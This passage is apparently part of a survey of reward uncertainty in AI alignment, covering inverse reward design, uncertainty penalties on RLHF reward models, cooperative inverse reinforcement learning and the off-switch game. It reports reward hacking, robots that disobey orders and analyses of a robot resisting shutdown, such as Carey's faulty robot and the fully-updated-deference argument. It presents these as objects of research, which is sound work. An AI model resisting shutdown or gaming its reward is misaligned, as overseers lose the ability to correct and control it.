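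Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines for the reward functions. Setting the starting state's value to zero under every reward function encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Setting the value of the average training features to zero encourages it to act much as it did in training. The third baseline scores each path relative to all the other available paths under the same reward function. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually contained a familiar kind of route. The researchers expected the best choice to vary by situation.

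### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 experiments used small simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version tested reward hacking. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava read as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal robot could head for the lava if the proxy relied on the wrong sensor. The posterior gave equal support to rewards based on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In both versions, the cautious robot touched lava much less often than the literal robot.

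The harder tests removed the indicators. Each terrain produced a different random pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer had no category for lava. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The first of two ways to turn these values into a proxy was to fit a linear formula directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. With this proxy, the cautious robot again avoided most lava, because some reward functions that penalised lava's pattern fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did.

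The other way was to train a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, and then to reward the labels. All the methods did worse with this proxy. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. For the cautious robot, the problem was that it tried to explain behaviour based on the labels using a reward that was linear in the 50 numbers, and the labels are not a linear function of those numbers.

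Counting only contact with lava favours caution, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. They list other limits. Inference requires solving planning problems explicitly, which is slow in complex environments. The true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates, and that condition would probably fail if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values and the reward had to be linear in them. The model of the designer does not account for systematic mistakes, and no real designers took part. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to dealing with wrong rewards.

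### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until the assistant picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she has forgotten overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight is best. To learn more, the assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. With one, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she chooses the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

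If Alice always chose perfectly, her choice from a list of five reward functions would have five possible outcomes. Asking her to compare them two at a time could reveal her whole ranking, which is one of 120 possible orderings. Short lists also make Z(w) easy to compute, because it covers only the options on the list.

The method picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the true reward. This favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, unless the only reason is that Alice would be unsure. Alice answers either by choosing from a short list or by setting the weights of one or a few features, for instance with sliders, while the others stay fixed.

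Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight shopping and on a 10-by-10 grid of hot and cold objects. They measured how much reward the agent lost in 100 new environments. Even with randomly chosen questions, short lists outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and choosing informative questions improved the results further. Questions about simple linear rewards were enough to learn a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When the true reward was wrongly modelled as linear too, the posterior became narrow but the agent performed badly in new environments.

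The method does not solve the lava problem. If a feature is missing from the training environment, choosing between reward functions there cannot reveal its weight. The agent also plans with the mean reward, so it is no more cautious while it is still unsure.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both problems. The agent groups the environments it meets in use into batches and asks the designer the same question about each environment in a batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously. In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, the method found the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, and ten were enough when each batch held ten environments. It needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features that earlier batches had lacked. The 2018 method, using one of its less compute-intensive ways of choosing questions, performed close to the best possible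 after about 50 answers, but its posterior never settled on the true reward.

Liampas also compared planning for the worst case at each step with a rule that subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of safety and reward. The cautious planner still earned much less than the ordinary one while the reward was uncertain, and it caught up only when the ordinary planner had also become nearly perfect. Liampas calls the cautious planner's tendency to stay in familiar places and ignore the goal "blindness to success". With a large enough penalty, an agent might choose a harmful action because it was certain of that action's reward.

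The designers in these simulations knew the true reward and compared options by calculating their value. Real designers would have to work out what each reward function leads to in each of the ten environments in a batch. Asking for one overall answer per batch would be less work, but when Liampas tried this, the posterior did not converge.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback on behaviour instead. A person compares an agent's behaviour under the proxy reward with that of a reference policy, and the method changes the proxy only where the proxy gives too much reward.

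### Caution in language-model training

A reward model, the learned function that scores a language model's outputs, is also a proxy. Training usually maximises its score minus a penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient κ, for moving away from the original language model. If several reward models, or one that also outputs an uncertainty estimate, give a range of scores for the same answer, the engineer has to choose a single number to use in training.

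Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious number. They imagine an opponent who can replace the distribution of scores with a worse one, but who pays κ times the distance between the two. The lowest total that the opponent can reach is

−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)],

where r is the uncertain reward. If r has a Gaussian distribution, this equals its mean minus its variance divided by 2κ. As κ grows, the opponent can change less and the score approaches the plain average. As κ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the worst case. Averaging several reward models, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance are therefore versions of one rule.

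The rewards for the short path across the lava, −8, −3 and 2, show how the versions compare.

| κ | Exact cautious score | Mean − variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 1 | −6.9 | −11.3 |
| 0.1 | −7.9 | −86.3 |

The detour is worth −6, so a robot using either score would cross the lava when κ is 10 and avoid it when κ is 1. With only three possible rewards, the Gaussian formula is a poor approximation when κ is small, and it gives a score far below −8, the worst possible outcome. Unlike the exact score, it also penalizes a path that might contain a pot of gold, because unusually high rewards increase the variance too.

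Caution doesn't follow from Bayesian reasoning alone, because the cautious score needs a separate reason to expect errors in the harmful direction. Hahami and colleagues also consider a standard Bayesian reading in which an answer's chance of counting as a success rises exponentially with its reward. Averaging that chance over the uncertainty gives a score of the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2κ, which makes uncertain answers more attractive. At κ = 1, the exact version of this score would value the short path at 0.9. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues choose to use the same κ for the opponent and the training penalty.

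Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have such a reason in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. Their reward models score each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. These models are often trained on attempts by a stronger language model than the one in use, so their scores are too high on average. The researchers first give more weight to the reward models that best explain held-out data, then shift weight towards those with lower scores, using the same exponential formula.

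The variance is useful only if it reflects how wrong the reward model is likely to be. Hahami and colleagues note that estimating the variance from five reward models gives a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is a derivation and does not test the score in training.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested an uncertainty penalty on a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Without the penalty, accuracy on school maths problems rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512, because a larger pool contained more bad answers that the reward model scored too highly. To measure uncertainty, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, so a large prediction error indicates an unusual answer. Subtracting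 a multiple of that error from the score raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers. In one case, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On BigBench-Hard, which has harder and mostly non-mathematical questions, choosing among 512 answers with the reward model alone gave 1.7% accuracy. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, still below the 22.1% from the penalty alone, because a penalty for uncertainty can't correct a reward model that is misleading even about ordinary answers.

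Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar limit on using several reward models in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose that all the reward models overrate long answers by the same amount. They would give the same scores if long answers really were that much better, so you can't detect the error from their average or their disagreement. In a test on 120 maths problems, with five reward models and 32 answers to choose from, choosing by the average score picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Choosing by the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement each picked a correct answer for 13. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the test could not have detected small differences between the rules. Using all five reward models was about three percentage points better than using one. Detecting an error that all the models share requires evidence from outside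 the group, such as answers that someone has checked.

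## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: uncertainty as a reason to defer

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design both start from evidence that a person has already produced. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine act in the same task and can respond to each other, so the person can supply evidence about the reward function while the machine works.

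Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, a state of the world and a value of θ, which fixes the reward function, are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from, which serves as the robot's prior. At every step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward.

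The robot shares the human's reward, so it earns reward when she gets what she wants. If it learns from watching her in the morning that she wants coffee, it should want her to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because both usually earn more once the robot knows more about θ. Researchers often call these games assistance games.

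### What the robot has to remember

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because a player's best move can depend on everything they have seen. Here the only private information is θ, and the human sees everything the robot sees, so she can work out what the robot believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule that names an action for each possible θ. The coordinator needs only the current state and the current probability of each θ to choose well. The robot can therefore play optimally without remembering past states and actions, as long as it keeps its posterior over θ.

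The remaining problem is large. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator chooses among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at every step. The solution also assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider infeasible with real people.

### Why a good teacher departs from expert behaviour

In the office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

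Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot expects expert behaviour from the human. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, acts as though it were 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

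In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), while one of each leads to 51. She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. (The cut-off of 1/3 in the earlier version of this example was only an illustration.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect on a simulated grid with two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, whereas a teaching path visited both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after teaching paths than after expert ones. It learned most when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, because a perfect expert would follow the same path under many reward functions.

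*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that expert behaviour can limit what the robot learns. If every action that is best for the person's true goal is also best for some other goal, the robot cannot be certain of her goal after seeing her take one, however reliable she is. The paper proposes a single round of mutual reasoning, in which the person picks her action with the robot's inference in mind and the robot interprets it as teaching. Under certain conditions, this is enough to reach an optimal solution of the whole game.

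### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a one-step game to ask whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which she knows but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

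If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The outcome is worth U or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, this expected value is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if nearly all of it is on positive values.

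Waiting helps the robot only because her choice depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, the expected value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and being off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she approves, so asking is worth 18 on average.

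Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability p, however much is at stake. When she is wrong, she turns down the good hotels and accepts the bad ones, which gives an average of 0.4 × −20, or −8. Asking is then worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p. Asking beats booking at once only if p is below about 0.31.

| Rob's choice | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −40 |
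| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if Alice never errs | 18 | 0 |
| Ask, if Alice errs one time in ten | 15.4 | −40 |

A worst-case planner gains nothing by asking Alice instead of switching itself off. If she never errs, both options have a worst-case value of 0, because she might refuse. If she might err at all, the planner switches itself off.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who follows the Boltzmann rule, so she errs less often when more is at stake. With a noise level τ (equal to 1/β, so zero means no errors), she allows the action with probability

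q(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/τ)).

If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[q′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here q′ is the slope of q, which measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her decision depends on U. The formula comes from subtracting the larger of μ and 0 from both sides of a standard identity for Gaussian variables, E[U q(U)] = μE[q(U)] + σ²E[q′(U)].

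For a Gaussian belief close to Rob's, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 29, Δ falls to zero when τ is a little above 40. At that point, Alice would approve a hotel worth −40 to her about 28% of the time.

As σ shrinks, the first term vanishes, so a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes that is the right result. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

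Making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. Uncertainty beyond that point made it worse at choosing what to propose, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

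### Obedience and performance

The toddler example shows that a robot can sometimes serve a person better by disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a game where a person gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. The robot infers her reward from the orders and acts on its mean estimate of that reward. If the robot's model is correct, this approach does at least as well on average as following every order, and strictly better overall if she makes mistakes. As the robot learns more, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her.

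A robot with the wrong model can do worse than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten relevant features, this could happen when the robot's model lacked some of them, which made it disobey too often. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

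"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a test for whether the robot's model of the reward is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that order. If it often would not have, it keeps obeying. The test relies on the robot picking the reward under which the orders are most probable, because such a robot follows a first order whenever some moderately sized reward would make that order the best one.

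*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that such checks miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check, but then performs the bad action every time.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the robot's reward function. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a faulty reward function, in which the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the human orders or what it believes about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% of games can raise her average by at most 1.9, so she loses on average however she plays.

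A shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to comply, because it still expects more from continuing. The robot is uncertain about θ, but its candidates don't include the true reward function, so nothing the human does can make stopping look better to it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can get an average of 0.9.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify and should work even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to interfere with the mechanism, and hard-coding it doesn't ensure this by itself. Designers could give the robot exactly as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing, but then even a slight extra benefit from either option would determine its choice.

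### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot contains a programming error, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a correctly programmed robot could end up in the same position by learning. This is the problem of fully updated deference, which Yudkowsky and Russell debated in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

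In this argument, the robot defers because the human's decision contains information about her reward. Once the robot has learned everything it can about that reward, her decision gives it no new information, and it has no further reason to defer. It may still be uncertain at that point, but if it expects that more evidence won't help, it can act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible. A robot that foresees this also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, because it expects to achieve more later. If its final estimate is far from what people want, its initial uncertainty will not have protected them.

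Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a robot that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. If people react to the plan with horror, the robot can learn only which colour they prefer.

Russell replies that this robot is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability. A small omission would do little harm. If the closest available reward still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the robot. Russell adds that while the robot is still uncertain, it has a reason to ask before doing anything that might be harmful, including continuing to observe.

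Much of the dispute is therefore about the prior. If the true reward is among the candidates and the robot learns correctly, then a fully informed robot that prefers to stay on is right by the human's own standard. But people want an off switch mainly as insurance against a failure of learning, and an incentive to defer that depends on successful learning can't provide that insurance. Yudkowsky expects every learning rule that anyone can now write down to settle on something far from human values, and says that even a perfect rule would produce a robot that is right but that people can't correct.

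The results on reward ambiguity support one step of Yudkowsky's argument, because a robot can learn all it can from people's behaviour and still be uncertain about the reward. They do not show that maximising the average of the reward functions that are still possible would be disastrous, and neither side calculated how far that average would be from what people want. Uncertainty is more useful as a temporary safeguard, while the robot still has a lot to learn from people.

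### When the robot knows something the human does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows the value of the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

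| Human's system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 7/4. Always deferring is therefore not optimal in this game, even though the human never errs and the assistant's only goal is to satisfy her preferences.

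If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is optimal again. Giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant by Garber and colleagues, the assistant asks less often when the human knows her exact system version than when she knows only its first digit. The extra detail lets the pair avoid the one combination of code and version that crashes her computer and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

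In these games, the human gains when the assistant acts alone, because its model is correct. But she has no way to check whether the model is correct, since Carey's faulty robot also acts alone.

### Agents that do not value learning

The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth points out that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update by Bayes' theorem. Some risk-averse agents turn down free information because they give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt about its own updating, which can also make it rational to refuse free information.

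An agent that values information may still choose not to defer, because deferring means it must follow the answer. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who never makes mistakes is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by hearing her answer if he were free to ignore it, but he would book whatever she said.

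Neth accepts that Rob is right to discount an unreliable answer when Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and if deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead.

### From small games to a building assistant

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

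An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. The block predictions serve as an approximate posterior over the goal. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, uses the network's predictions to compare possible sequences of moves.

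Training also needed a simulated human. Reward-maximising models built much faster than real people, and models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined planning with imitation, which it learned from recordings of five people over 18 sessions. The table gives results with this simulated human, which completed about 90% of each house with or without help.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
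|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Then fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions to build with it than alone. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the others.

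This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully on uncertainty over an enormous set of goals. The experiment had no off switch, so it did not test the assistant's incentive to accept one. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, but they have not tried it. The actions would be messages, the hidden goal would be a written task, and another model would play the user.

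### Whether people have one utility function

People's wishes may not always determine which of two outcomes is better. Recent critics argue that a single utility function, which scores every outcome on one scale, is the wrong thing for a robot to be uncertain about.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options she finds incomparable. She may choose differently the next time, and a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will interpret the change as a mistake. By the off-switch result, mistakes weaken the robot's reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let the robot represent the two options as incomparable for her. They also propose giving her instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task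 could outweigh it. The robot would then have reason to obey regardless of how much it still had to learn.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can't be measured on a common scale, so assuming a utility function is already a moral commitment. Keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because the robot must eventually choose one action, and asking a person every time would be impractical at scale.

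Berlin's view is influential but contested, and a single scale may be adequate for a task like building a house. Spizzirri mainly criticizes any specification that stops changing. An assistance game continually updates the probabilities of its candidate rewards, but the set of candidates usually stays fixed. Adding more candidates would not answer the objection, because each would still rank every pair of outcomes.
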